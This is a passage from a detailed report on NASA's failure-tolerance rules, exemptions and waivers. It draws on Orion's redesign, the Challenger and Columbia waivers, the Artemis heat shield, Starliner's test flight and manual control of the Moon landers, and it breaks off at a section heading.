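Nobody appears to have published how much mass Orion saved by losing backups. The inspector general's figures show only how much the project had to remove, and part of that came from other changes. For example, Harris reported that NASA was considering leaving out the airbags that would cushion the landing. Weight remained a problem after the redesign. The independent board that reviewed Orion listed threats to its weight margin in January 2008, and in 2009 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, still described reducing the capsule's mass as a considerable hurdle.

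The effect on safety is also hard to establish. Hatfield said the project meant to keep the spacecraft within the same safety targets as before. Four years later, NASA credited the redesign with improving Orion's ability to minimise the probability of losing the crew. Neither gave estimates of that probability from before and after the redesign.

The requirement was unsettled in January 2008. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the review board that month listed the need for an adequate definition of loss of crew and loss of mission among the project's significant technical issues. A calculated improvement means little if the definition of a loss changes between calculations.

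Even with a fixed definition, an improved estimate would be weak evidence. Engineers had used risk estimates to choose which backups to restore, so they should have expected the estimate to improve whether or not the inputs were accurate. The original design was also too heavy for its mission, so NASA could not have flown it as a safer alternative.

According to Do, the redesign uncovered many safety-critical areas that the written requirements did not explicitly cover. NASA used a similar method from the start for Altair, Constellation's Moon lander. Its designers began with the lightest vehicle that could do the mission, then added equipment that analysis showed would make it safer or more reliable.

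The redesigned capsule did not go through a full formal review at the time. NASA held the scheduled review in the summer of 2007 on the old, overweight design and declared the review a success, even though engineers were already replacing that design. Lockheed Martin received a $41.4 million fee that depended partly on holding the review by the end of August. The inspector general objected that specialists had not checked much of the new design against its requirements. NASA disagreed that the new design needed another review, and the inspector general accepted that experts had eventually examined it outside the formal process.

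### Why NASA changed the rule

NASA began redesigning Orion around one-failure tolerance in 2007, while the two-failure directive was still in force. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* lists the redesign as a way of implementing the 2008 rule, although the redesign began first. According to the same presentation, NASA drew on Orion's early experience when it wrote the new rule.

NASA also had reasons other than weight. Historical data for launch vehicles suggested that reliability improved greatly from zero- to one-failure tolerance, but very little from one to two. NASA had also flown crews before the shuttle without a universal two-failure rule. In the Mercury and Gemini programmes of the 1960s, it added some redundancy to existing rockets and took special care in building them.

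The new rule also ended the confusion over aborts, which no longer counted toward failure tolerance. But because NASA lowered the minimum tolerance at the same time, Ares I could still have three strings. Programmes could also now budget reliability as they did mass or power.

### Backup software for Orion but not for Ares

A software error that disables one string will almost always disable identical strings too (a beta factor close to 100%), so Constellation's engineers considered backup software separately from the number of computers. They recommended backup software for Orion but not for Ares I.

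For Ares I, engineers compared ways to prevent, remove, tolerate and work around software errors. They estimated that a backup program would add a load equal to 20% to 40% of the primary software's. They judged that the coding methods already planned were good enough for a small program and a short flight.

Orion's backup program would run on a different kind of computer during periods when the crew could not wait for the main software to recover. These included launch, re-entry, and manoeuvres such as an engine burn to leave the Moon for Earth or backing away during a docking. During re-entry, the crew would also be able to roll the capsule and fire its explosive devices by hand.

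Orion's engineers asked for an additional computer while removing other backups to save weight. This fits Miller and colleagues' conclusion that a dissimilar backup is worth more than another identical one. The decision about Ares I relied more on judgement, because nobody had measured how often a new program of that size would fail.

### Trusting the estimates

Critics of these changes could object that NASA relaxed a safety rule because of estimates that, by its own account, it could not validate. Estimates of the beta factor, for example, vary widely. The shuttle's risk assessment used 2.5% for electronics. Jones cites a review of 473 anomalies on 40 shuttle flights after *Challenger*, which classed 11% as common-cause failures. He also reports that design errors and other common causes were behind about half of the problems with the space station's oxygen generator between 2009 and 2014.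 These figures cover different equipment and kinds of problem, but the choice among them greatly changes the calculated risk. If two strings each fail on 1 mission in 1,000, the risk that both fail is 1 in 38,500 with a beta factor of 2.5%, 1 in 9,000 with 11%, and 1 in 2,000 with 50%.

This uncertainty does not make a third identical string more attractive, because a higher beta factor makes an extra copy less useful. A mistake about how often a single string fails is more dangerous. Jones reports that life-support equipment on the space station usually failed about ten times as often as predicted. If a string expected to fail on 1 mission in 100 actually failed on 1 in 10, a third string would remove 58% of the remaining risk, but engineers would think it removed only 15%.

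Orion's life-support system was one of the systems that lost a second backup. Failures on the space station did not endanger anyone, but its crew, unlike a crew near the Moon, can receive spare parts or return to Earth quickly.

Mass used for a backup that adds little safety is not available for one that adds more. For the pair of strings that fails on 1 mission in 19,600, a third identical string would reduce the risk by about 1 in 1.1 million per mission. A dissimilar backup that works 90% of the time would reduce it by about 1 in 21,800, or 50 times as much. A programme that only counts how many failures a system can tolerate could choose either one as its second backup.

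This reply is convincing where engineers spent the mass they saved on better protection, such as Orion's emergency means of returning to Earth, but less so where they removed a backup only to meet the weight limit. That limit depended on NASA's choice of rocket. If managers had been unable to relax the failure-tolerance rule, they would have had to consider a more powerful rocket or a less ambitious mission.

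NASA kept some protection against bad estimates by requiring at least one-failure tolerance. In the table of illustrative figures, the first backup made losing the function about 20 times less likely when a string failed on 1 mission in 1,000, and 7 times less likely when it failed on 1 in 10. The first backup was therefore worth including even if engineers had badly misjudged a string's reliability. Whether to add a second was a much closer decision, and NASA relied on estimates mainly for that.

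### A three-part requirement

In a report dated May 2007, a month before Orion's redesign began, Miller and colleagues proposed a different way to combine rules and estimates. NASA's astronaut office had asked for a fresh look at how to build safe spacecraft, and the team recommended defining safety by three requirements together: failure tolerance, a limit on the probability of failure, and adherence to proven practices and standards.

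They considered two-failure tolerance a good philosophy if each failure was unlikely on its own, the two together were extremely unlikely, and no common cause could defeat the backups. They doubted that the last condition usually held. Most failures in space, they wrote, come from manufacturing flaws, design errors or harsh conditions that can affect several components, rather than from one component breaking at random. A developer who only had to count failures could claim that a spacecraft was safe because it had enough backups.

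The team also warned against passing the two-failure rule down to each subsystem, which is roughly what had happened on Orion. It wanted engineers to look first at what the whole spacecraft could do. For example, the small thrusters that turn a capsule can sometimes replace a failed main engine, providing a dissimilar backup without adding another engine. Getting the crew home takes fewer functions than completing the mission, so an emergency system can be much simpler than the one it replaces.

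To show that a design meets a probability limit, engineers have to investigate what could fail, compare designs and defend their choices. The team valued the limit more for this work than for the final number.

Proven practices address common-cause failures most directly. Two identical valves with the same manufacturing flaw satisfy a one-failure rule even though the flaw could make both fail, and a PRA will understate their risk if nobody knows about the flaw. An inspection or a realistic test might find it before launch. The team therefore wanted the safety requirement itself to include established methods of design, manufacture, independent review, inspection, testing and operation.

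But this part of the requirement can also become a set of rules that people follow without thinking. Orion's main contract imposed about 75 sets of standards and directives, by NASA's count. The standard for lifting equipment alone contained 996 mandatory statements. NASA concluded that even a programme of Constellation's size could not adapt so many requirements to its needs. It recommended turning most of the requirements into guidelines, and checking contractors' own methods instead of making contractors prove that they met each requirement.

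## What happens when a hazard cannot meet the rule

A capsule can carry a second computer, but not a second hull or heat shield. For hazards like the failure of these parts, NASA can grant an exemption or a waiver. The failure-tolerance rule itself provides for exemptions, so a spacecraft with one still complies. A waiver lets the spacecraft fly without meeting a requirement.

A single part can need both an exemption and a waiver. The rule doesn't require a fuel tank to have a backup wall, as long as the wall meets an approved standard for strength. If the tank turns out to be weaker than the standard requires, the programme needs a waiver from the standard despite the exemption. Bayt makes this point about deep-space missions, for which the two procedures compare as follows.

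| | Exemption | Waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The spacecraft complies without failure tolerance | The spacecraft does not comply, but may fly |
| Grounds | Other controls make up for the missing backup | NASA accepts the risk of not complying |
| Who decides | Programme manager approves; Technical Authorities and the Johnson director concur | Head of the exploration systems directorate endorses; senior safety, engineering and medical officials and the Johnson director concur |
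| Record | Part of the hazard report | A separate waiver, with its supporting case |

The case for an exemption should look much like the case for a waiver. The main difference is that NASA grants an exemption when it concludes that the hazard is under control, and a waiver when it concludes that the hazard isn't fully under control but decides to fly anyway.

### What replaces a backup

The 2023 standard exempts three kinds of failure from the rule: structural failure of pressure-vessel walls, of pressurised lines, and of the primary structure, which carries the spacecraft's main loads. The programme must control them with approved standards and margins that allow for the lack of a backup. Other hazards can qualify case by case if failure tolerance cannot control them. NASA gives radiation, electromagnetic interference, strikes by orbital debris and the aerodynamic shape of the spacecraft's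 shell as examples of hazards that engineers usually control through margins. Without this option, programmes would have to process waivers for many hazards that a backup could not control.

Extra care at each stage of a part's life takes the place of a backup. Designers use larger factors of safety. Manufacturers put special controls on critical processes and tell workers which parts matter most. Testers run parts longer than a mission would, or keep one "fleet leader" ahead of the others in hours of use so that it shows wear first. Analysts check models against tests and look for trends in failures. Inspectors use criteria written for the particular part, and the government can insist on inspecting it at set points.

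Bayt expects a part given the structural exemption to keep its full normal margins, such as a safety factor of 1.4 on strength and a design life four times what the mission needs. A tank that holds 100 bar in flight would have to withstand 140 bar, and one filled ten times during the mission would have to survive 40 fillings.

Margins are very effective if engineers know the loads. Suppose tanks of one design burst at 160 bar on average, with a standard deviation of 10 bar. If burst pressures follow a normal distribution, the chance that a tank bursts at 100 bar is about 1 in a billion. But if something unexpected raises the pressure by 30%, to 130 bar, the chance is about 1 in 740, which is more than a million times higher.

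Bayt lists twelve kinds of information that reviewers typically want for case-by-case exemptions. Suppose a capsule has a single valve that must open before the engine can fire for the trip home. The programme would explain why it didn't fit a second valve and what it would gain by leaving one out. It would say how long the crew depends on the valve and how soon a failure would harm them. It would describe the standards, environments and tests that apply, the valve's flight record, and how reliably the supplier can make it. It would report the valve's calculated reliability and its effect on the spacecraft's overall risk. It would also say whether the crew could repair the valve in time, and whether flying without a backup placed any limits on the mission.

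Some answers count against an exemption. The programme may have to control the hazard differently if it plans to rely on analysis instead of tests, if the environment is new or poorly understood, or if a failure is unexplained.

The rule's wording is narrower than this guidance. It allows an exemption for hazards that "cannot be controlled using failure tolerance", but reviewers may ask for designs with and without a backup and compare their risks. A programme could therefore seek an exemption for a part that could have a backup by arguing that the spacecraft is safer without the backup.

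Bayt also allows a programme to justify an exemption with a reliability figure in selected cases, if it verifies the figure with suitable confidence limits and bases it substantially on real tests. To show with 90% confidence that a valve works 99.9% of the time, testers would need about 2,300 successful openings in a row. That many tests would be impractical for an engine or a parachute. Engineers can learn more from a few units by testing them until they break, because that shows how far the flight conditions are from the point of failure.

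### Orion's two categories

According to *Trends in Human Spaceflight* (Green, Havenhill and colleagues, 2019), NASA required the Orion capsule to tolerate any single failure, with two categories of exception. The first, design for minimum risk, broadly covers parts such as tanks and structures where a backup is impractical. The second, zero-failure-tolerant hardware, covers parts where one failure could cause a catastrophe and the programme has accepted a design without a backup. Both need agreement from the Technical Authorities and from Orion's own safety and engineering review panel.

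Green and colleagues, most of them at NASA's Glenn Research Center, studied how well such rules had worked. They used post-mission reports and NASA's database of problems and corrective actions to compare the safety criteria for Apollo, the shuttle and Orion with problems recorded on the ground and in flight. They looked most closely at propulsion parts in Orion's two categories, because designs, materials and inspection methods had changed since the earlier programmes.

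In some cases, serious failures and narrow escapes supported NASA's decisions to keep or adapt a requirement, while in others the record pointed to a need for new guidelines. Green and colleagues did not propose a universal set of requirements, and warned that attempts to prevent a repeat of past failures "will not guarantee future success". Anomaly records are also a limited guide to the safety of parts with no backup. Such a part has to fail very rarely, so even an unsafe one may leave few records before it causes an accident.

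Orion engineers track these parts in a critical items list. Fernandez, Riddlebaugh and colleagues describe the underlying analysis for ground tests of Orion's main engine in *Initial Criticality Assessments to Guide FMEAs on Rocket Engine Hot Fire Testing*. They ranked each function by the worst result of its failure, ignoring any backups. Criticality 1 meant the loss of a life or the vehicle, and criticality 2 meant damage to a vehicle system or loss of the mission. Everything else was criticality 3 and needed no further analysis. A flange on the fuel line was criticality 1 because a leak could cause a fire or an explosion.

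During design, engineers use the analysis to find single points of failure they might be able to remove. Once NASA has fixed the design, the list records why each remaining item is acceptable and which tests, inspections and process controls keep it acceptable. If the design changes, engineers have to revisit those reasons. They also report the status of every item at the review before each flight.

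A flight record can supply only part of such a case, as the test engine illustrates. It had flown on 31 shuttle missions and fired 162 times. Even if every firing had been perfect, the record would show with 95% confidence only that the engine's failure rate was below about 1 in 55 firings. Other engines of the same type add evidence, but much of the assurance still has to come from margins, inspections and tests.

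### Gaps in the standards

An exemption provides little protection if the approved standards leave out the way a part fails. In *Lessons Learned and Gaps in Standards Related to Controlling Catastrophic Hazards*, Hurlbert and Albright (2025) of Johnson Space Center found many such omissions in the standards for spacecraft propulsion. They and colleagues across NASA compared existing standards with known hazards and past failures, then drafted a new propulsion standard, JSC-67723, and presented it to industry for comment in June 2025.

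The requirements in the draft fall into three groups: those that an existing standard already covered, those that needed clarifying or strengthening, and those that filled a gap. Of the 46 requirements in the opening chapter, which deals with how the propulsion system fits into the vehicle, 14 were already covered, 7 needed clarifying or strengthening, and 25 filled gaps. Many requirements had existed only in the paperwork of individual programmes such as the shuttle, so a company building a new spacecraft would not find them in a general standard.

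Some of the gaps correspond to accidents or near misses. On one Apollo flight, the capsule dumped raw fuel during descent, and the burning fuel damaged part of the parachute rigging. On another, thruster propellant entered the cabin during descent and a crew member lost consciousness. The draft would require engineers to check whether vented propellant could damage nearby materials or enter the cabin.

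Another example is the failed Mars Polar Lander. Engineers found a valve problem only after the loss, when they fired a complete propulsion system on the ground, and they could reproduce it only in that kind of test. A valve could pass every valve test and still fail because of how the rest of the system behaved. Hurlbert and Albright would require a complete system test with flight-like parts, propellants and firing sequences.

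The draft would also limit what counts as design for minimum risk. Insulation blankets and tape would not qualify, so a spacecraft's temperature control would have to keep working if either failed. Hurlbert and Albright would make many recommendations mandatory requirements, but would accept an alternative design if it met their intent and the company verified it by test or inspection.

A programme can meet the exemption's conditions by following approved standards, but this work shows that reviewers may not notice when a standard omits a hazard. More requirements would help with failures that NASA has already seen, but would help less with a new engine that fails in unfamiliar ways. They would also add to the burden that Constellation's managers found unmanageable.

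### How NASA grants a waiver

NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010, revised 2021) sets out the agency's general procedure for safety waivers. The organisation asking for the waiver first works out whether breaking the requirement would increase the risk. If it would, the request must include a plan to reduce that risk, with dates or milestones for reducing it or for complying with the requirement. Specialists get a chance to comment, and officials record any objections with the request.

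A safety official then decides whether the request is within NASA policy, and a manager senior to the requester separately decides whether to accept the risk. The safety official's signature "does not imply any acceptance of the associated risk", and the programme cannot act on it alone. The managers who benefit from the waiver therefore remain responsible for the risk.

NASA handles most requests for relief from a requirement at the level where they arise. Under the 2008 guidance *Waiver FAQs*, a project seeking relief from an engineering requirement applied to its own chief engineer. Relief from the human-rating directive, however, needs approval from the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance. The directive still contained the failure-tolerance rule when NASA last revised this procedure. If officials still disagree about a waiver from the directive, the NASA Administrator decides.

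If normal approval of a waiver would take too long, the senior safety official and senior manager on site can sign one for the immediate operation and a fixed period. If time is critical, an official who is off site can agree verbally, but the person leading the operation must write the agreement down before the work goes ahead, and the official must sign it as soon as reasonably possible. The officials who normally approve waivers review the decision afterwards and may require a full waiver. A programme can adapt a requirement without a waiver if the change fully meets the requirement's intent and adds no risk, but it must still document the change.

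### The shuttle's booster joint

NASA waived its requirement for a backup on the joint whose failure later destroyed *Challenger*. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to the joint's original design.

Workers assembled each shuttle booster's steel case from segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, had based the joint on the Titan III rocket's, which had one O-ring, and added a second as a backup.

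Tests in 1977 showed that the second O-ring, the backup, might not seal. As pressure rose after ignition, the case bulged and the two sides of the joint moved slightly apart, which could leave the ring too loose. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center considered the design unacceptable, but Thiokol held that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable".

In 1980 NASA nevertheless classified the joint as criticality 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. In the same entry of the critical items list, NASA acknowledged that nobody knew whether the second O-ring would seal once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure. After more tests, NASA changed the classification to criticality 1 in December 1982, which officially made the joint a single point of failure.

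That put it in conflict with the shuttle's rule that every subsystem except primary structure, thermal protection and pressure vessels had to survive at least one failure. NASA headquarters waived the requirement for the joint on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth shuttle flight. The argument for the waiver was that both O-rings would work in the first moments after ignition, and that tests showed the first ring could seal safely on its own after that.

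The waiver acknowledged that a leak could kill the crew, but some people at NASA and Thiokol still believed that the joint had a backup. Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed the joint as criticality 1R when *Challenger* was lost.

The flights also produced evidence against the waiver's reasoning. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but it eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. After more erosion in February 1984, engineers calculated that the worst possible erosion was about 2.3 millimetres. An O-ring with 2.4 millimetres cut away had sealed in the laboratory, so they concluded that flights could continue. In April 1985, gas burned about 4.3 millimetres into the first O-ring in a booster's nozzle joint, then damaged the second.

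NASA responded in July 1985 with a launch constraint, which is supposed to stop flights until someone resolves a problem. Marshall's booster manager then lifted the constraint for one flight after another. The commission found that NASA had no system to make every level of management consider such constraints and the decisions to lift them.

*Challenger* launched on 28 January 1986 in far colder weather than any earlier shuttle. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, Thiokol engineers had warned the night before that cold could stiffen the O-rings and cause a disaster, but company executives and Marshall managers rejected a delay. A joint in the right booster leaked, and the commission found no evidence that any other part of the shuttle contributed to the failure.

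The argument for the waiver was based on how the seal behaved in tests, not on any of the widely differing estimates of how often a whole booster might fail. Nobody had a reliable estimate of how likely the joint was to fail in cold weather.

But the flight record did contain a warning, which appeared when the commission later sorted the earlier flights by O-ring temperature. All four flights at 17°C or below had heat damage to an O-ring or gas leaking past one, compared with three of the 20 flights at 19°C or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. Looking only at the flights with damage hid this pattern, because some of them had been warm. The pattern was a strong reason to delay the launch until someone understood the effect, although the calculation doesn't give the probability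 of losing a shuttle.

The failure-tolerance rule partly worked, because it forced NASA to admit in writing that the joint had no dependable backup. But the waiver then let flights continue without setting an erosion limit that would cancel the waiver. NASA could have set a simple limit by requiring flights to stop if erosion ever exceeded the calculated maximum. Erosion in the nozzle joint exceeded that maximum nine months before the accident.

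### Waivers that nobody reviewed

After NASA lost *Columbia* in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle, including those with backups. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%, and more than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

*Florida Today* reported a lower total of 1,672 accepted flaws in critical systems, still twice as many as when *Challenger* was lost, according to Space.com's *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*. This total is probably lower because it counts different categories of item.

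A large number of waivers does not by itself show that a vehicle is dangerous. The shuttle had many parts that could not have backups, and a rule with broader exemptions would have led to fewer waivers for the same hardware. NASA's current rule does lead to fewer waivers, so a modern spacecraft's count cannot be compared with the shuttle's.

The lack of review is more worrying, because a waiver granted ten years ago rests on the evidence available then, while parts age, suppliers change and flights reveal new problems. With more than 3,000 waivers, managers also had little chance of noticing the few that mattered most. The board found that shuttle safety staff "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support", even when they had the tools to provide it.

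NASA later reviewed the waivers and removed the outdated ones. Wayne Hale, then the shuttle programme's deputy manager, said the remaining waivers would keep managers' attention on "our real problems". Removing the outdated waivers made the list more useful but didn't make the vehicle any safer.

Better paperwork might not have saved *Columbia* either. The shuttle's specifications prohibited its fuel tank from shedding debris that could damage the orbiter, yet foam had broken off on most flights for which NASA had usable pictures. After many safe landings, managers came to treat foam damage mainly as a repair job between flights. They accepted this departure from the specifications because it had not yet caused a disaster, much as their predecessors had with the O-rings.

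### The Artemis heat shield

Orion's heat shield is a more recent example of a part that cannot have a backup. The shield is about five metres across, and its outer material, Avcoat, is supposed to char and wear away gradually, carrying heat with it. If the shield fails badly during the return from the Moon, the crew cannot abort or switch to another system.

NASA first flew this version of the shield around the Moon on Artemis I, an uncrewed mission in 2022. Orion returned safely, but charred material had broken off in pieces at more than 100 places, which NASA's models had not predicted.

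In December 2024, NASA said trapped gas had damaged the Artemis I heat shield, which is made of Avcoat. Avcoat produces gas as it heats up, and the gas is supposed to escape through the porous char. Artemis I used a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises and then descends again. Between the two dips, the surface heated more slowly, so less porous char formed, but the material underneath kept producing gas. The pressure built up until the Avcoat cracked. Tests before the flight had not revealed the problem because they used higher heating rates, at which the char let the gas out.

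The shield for Artemis II, the first crewed mission, was already attached to its capsule. NASA decided to keep it and shorten the skip in Orion's flight path, so that the capsule would spend less time in the conditions that caused the cracking. It argued that engineers had reproduced the damage on the ground and that an independent review team agreed about the cause. The cabin temperature on Artemis I had also stayed comfortable, so a crew would have been safe.

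Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist who flew on the first shuttle mission after the *Columbia* accident, publicly opposed the decision. He argued that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to predict how it would start and spread, and so could not know how much margin was left. He also saw NASA repeating its pattern from before the shuttle accidents by treating a safe return as evidence that damage was acceptable.

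Camarda was right that the comfortable cabin was weak evidence of the heat shield's safety, because one safe return cannot show how close the shield came to failing. Shuttle booster O-rings had also survived erosion on flights before the *Challenger* accident. But NASA had a better case for the shield than it had had for the booster joint. It had stopped to investigate, identified a physical cause, reproduced it in tests and changed the conditions that produced it. It was still uncertain whether the tests and models accounted for everything that would happen to a full-sized shield on the new path, which no capsule had yet flown.

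NASA flew four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026, and they returned safely. One safe return is weak evidence about the probability of failure, since a shield that failed on 1 flight in 20 would still have a 95% chance of surviving one flight. The condition of the returned shield is more informative, because engineers can compare the material it lost with what they predicted for the new path. NASA had already decided before the flight not to rely on the new path alone for later missions. It planned to make the Avcoat on those missions' shields more consistently porous so that gas could escape.

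## Both requirements on company-owned spacecraft and Moon landers

NASA increasingly buys flights on spacecraft that companies design, build and own. Boeing and SpaceX developed capsules this way to take astronauts to the space station, and SpaceX and Blue Origin are developing Moon landers. NASA still requires failure tolerance and limits the calculated risk to the crew, but both requirements are now terms in a contract. NASA sees less of the design while engineers are working on it, and it usually has to negotiate any changes it wants.

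### How the contracts work

In September 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing, for up to $4.2 billion, and SpaceX, for up to $2.6 billion. Congress's auditors examined the arrangement in GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018). The companies made the design decisions and would operate the spacecraft, with NASA's engineers available to help. To show that it had met a requirement, a company sent NASA evidence and asked it to approve a "verification closure notice".

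A safety official had to approve 89 notices from each company, on matters such as the ability to abort a launch. NASA had expected all the evidence by 2017. By March 2018 it had approved two of Boeing's notices and none of SpaceX's. The companies, the programme and two independent review bodies worried that NASA could not review the rest in time.

Under a fixed-price contract, NASA pays when it changes a requirement. By April 2018 such changes had added about $191 million to Boeing's contract and $91 million to SpaceX's. NASA had also spent about $27 million on extra parachute tests for Boeing and $34 million on tests for SpaceX. A late safety improvement therefore costs NASA money and usually causes delay, while granting relief from a requirement can save money and time.

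GAO also found that the commercial crew programme's chief safety officer was serving as its Technical Authority for safety, so the same person managed safety for the programme and was supposed to check that work independently.

### The failure-tolerance clause

NASA's requirements for these flights, CCT-REQ-1130, begin with much the same general rule as the human-rating standard. A company must provide "failure tolerance for the control of catastrophic hazards", against at least one failure.

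The rule is stricter for the systems that navigate and steer the spacecraft during the deorbit burn (the engine firing that slows it enough to drop out of orbit), re-entry and landing. These need "dual failure tolerance or single failure tolerance with dissimilar redundancy", so a company can fit three similar copies of a system or two versions that work differently. Parachutes and the surfaces that steer a vehicle through the air only have to meet the general rule. The usual structural exemptions apply.

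NASA is strict about what counts as a backup. Two spare electronics boxes in a locker do not count, because the crew would have to install them. An unguided ballistic entry does not count either, even though the Soyuz can make one and is the main example of dissimilar redundancy in NASA's human-rating standard. A company may still count ballistic entry when it calculates the probability of losing the crew.

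The conditions for exceptions are looser. NASA may accept less than the minimum failure tolerance if analysis can quantify the added risk "with sufficient confidence", if NASA finds the risk acceptable, or if standards and margins control the hazard. Because an "or" joins these conditions, NASA could, on a literal reading, grant an exception solely because it found the risk acceptable. Protection against common causes is also limited. Under the document, companies "should" separate redundant systems so that one event does not destroy both, but this is a guideline, not a requirement.

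### Four ways to judge one number

The contracts also required each company to show a loss-of-crew risk no higher than 1 in 270. The programme had listed failure to meet this requirement among its top risks since 2015, and through 2017 it still warned that both companies might fall short.

Orbital debris, the largest contributor to the calculated risk, was part of the difficulty. NASA updated its debris model in 2014, after setting the requirement, and the new model made the limit harder to meet. In 2018, GAO found that different parts of NASA planned to judge the result differently.

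| Who would judge | Limit | Debris model | Credit for inspections at the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | New | Yes |
| Programme office | 1 in 270 | Old | No |
| Contracting officer | 1 in 270 | New for SpaceX, old for Boeing | No |
| Programme's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | New | No |

The 1 in 200 limit came from a change the programme made after signing the contracts, so it did not replace the 1 in 270 that the companies had agreed to. The 1 in 150 limit came from a 2011 safety memorandum. It is the loosest of the three, but a company could meet 1 in 270 under the old debris model and still miss 1 in 150 under the new one. GAO gave Boeing as an example of how this could happen.

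NASA officials also disagreed about how to use the number. Under the 2011 memorandum, a risk above the threshold would trigger a review of whether to terminate the programme. The programme manager considered the number most useful as a design tool, and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned in its annual report for 2017 against treating it as an absolute measure of the risk in flight. Both companies had added debris shielding to improve their results, which is some evidence for the manager's view.

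GAO recommended that NASA decide how to determine its tolerance for loss of crew, and NASA partly agreed. GAO later recorded that Boeing met the loss-of-crew requirement in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020, two months before SpaceX first carried astronauts. If the terms the contracting officer described still applied, the two results were based on different debris models and would not show which capsule was safer.

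### Starliner's test flight

Boeing's Starliner capsule first carried people in June 2024, when Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew it to the space station for a planned stay of about eight days. It returned to Earth in September without them. NASA released its investigation report in February 2026, and SpaceQ (2026) reproduced the main findings.

Starliner's propulsion system lacked the two-failure tolerance that NASA's rule required for the deorbit burn. The flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch, almost five years after Boeing had passed the loss-of-crew test. Either the risk model left out the weakness, or the model included it and nobody compared the model with the rule.

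During the approach to the station, Starliner's software detected faults in five of the small thrusters on the service module, the section behind the crew's capsule, and switched them off. The spacecraft temporarily could not fully control its position and orientation. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the five thrusters, which allowed Starliner to dock. The investigators thought the most likely cause was a combination of oxidiser partly turning to vapour, Teflon parts in the valves bulging into the flow, and heavy demand from the guidance system.

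Helium, which pushes propellant to the thrusters, leaked from seven of the module's eight manifolds. Investigators blamed seals degraded by the oxidiser and poorly fitting O-rings. If the manifolds leaked independently, each with a 10% chance, the chance of seven or more leaks would be about 1 in 1.4 million. So many leaks suggest a shared weakness, which adding more manifolds with the same seals would not have removed.

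NASA and Boeing spent the summer firing thrusters in orbit and testing others on the ground, but could not establish how the thrusters would behave during the return. In August 2024 NASA decided that, given this uncertainty and the lack of agreement among its experts, the return flight did not meet its requirements for carrying people. It moved Wilmore and Williams to a SpaceX Crew Dragon, which brought them home in March 2025.

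NASA does not appear to have published a loss-of-crew probability for the return, and The Space Review notes that the report's sections on the leaks and thruster failures are heavily redacted. Any such figure would have been poorly supported, because the probability that several thrusters would fail together depended on a physical cause that engineers had not confirmed. NASA was still working on the root cause 18 months after Starliner landed. Engineers could have widened the range of inputs to reflect this uncertainty, but they would have had to guess how far.

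The empty capsule landed safely, although one of the crew module's thrusters failed to fire during the descent, leaving that system unable to tolerate another failure. The safe landing doesn't show that NASA was too cautious, because NASA couldn't measure the risk and could avoid it by bringing the crew home another way.

That alternative existed because NASA had paid two companies. A second, dissimilar spacecraft is a valuable backup only if NASA is willing to ground the first. But NASA's wish to keep two companies flying had at times overridden technical concerns about Starliner, according to Aerospace America's report on the investigation.

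Investigators blamed NASA's "hands-off contract approach" for limiting what the agency knew about the capsule, and Boeing for weak systems engineering and poor oversight of subcontractors. The contract cannot be the whole explanation, since SpaceX carried crews successfully for years under the same type of contract, but it did make NASA more dependent on how well each company checked its own work. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, also spoke of "lost muscle memory" in the agency's engineering skills. Even with better access to Starliner's design, NASA needed engineers who would notice that a backup was missing.

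### Manual control of the Moon landers

NASA uses similar contracts for its Moon landers, SpaceX's Starship and Blue Origin's Blue Moon. In its March 2026 report, *NASA’s Management of the Human Landing System Contracts*, NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that the agency had controlled costs well, with SpaceX's contract growing by 6% and Blue Origin's by less than 1%. The OIG's safety findings were less favourable, and one concerned a fixed rule that NASA had already waived once for SpaceX.

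NASA requires a spacecraft's crew to be able to take manual control in every phase of flight, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). Under the agency's human-rating rules, the crew must be able to bypass the automatic guidance and steer the vehicle themselves; choosing from options the guidance system offers does not count. Manual control works as a dissimilar backup because a pilot is unlikely to make the same mistake as the software.

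NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship's design meets this requirement, and NASA's tracking shows the problem getting worse. The inspector general is concerned that they may reach the critical design review, where they settle the detailed design, without a solution. Automatic landing could then become the only method available, or SpaceX could face expensive late changes. The inspector general judged that this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver to protect the schedule. Blue Origin had not yet made its key decisions on manual control.

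NASA set the precedent when it waived the requirement for Crew Dragon. By then SpaceX had flown a cargo version of the capsule for years, whereas Starship will have no comparable record of landing on the Moon.

A simple calculation shows why that record matters. Suppose pilots would save half of the landings on which the automatic system failed, but on 1 flight in 200 they would mistakenly take over from a working system, and a quarter of those mistakes would be fatal.

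| Automatic landing fails | Risk without manual control | Risk with manual control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 89 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 667 |

Manual control nearly halves the risk with the unreliable system but triples it with the reliable one, because the pilots then make more mistakes than they correct failures. A waiver can therefore make sense for a proven vehicle but be dangerous for an unproven one. Nobody can yet say how reliable Starship's automatic landings on the Moon will be.

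Manual control also has limits as a backup, because a pilot can replace a faulty guidance system but not the thrusters it commands. It is still useful on a lander, whose sensors may misjudge ground that nobody has visited. Neil Armstrong took over on Apollo 11 when the automatic guidance was steering the lander toward a field of boulders.

The inspector general recommended that NASA review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the landers, and NASA agreed.

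### One elevator

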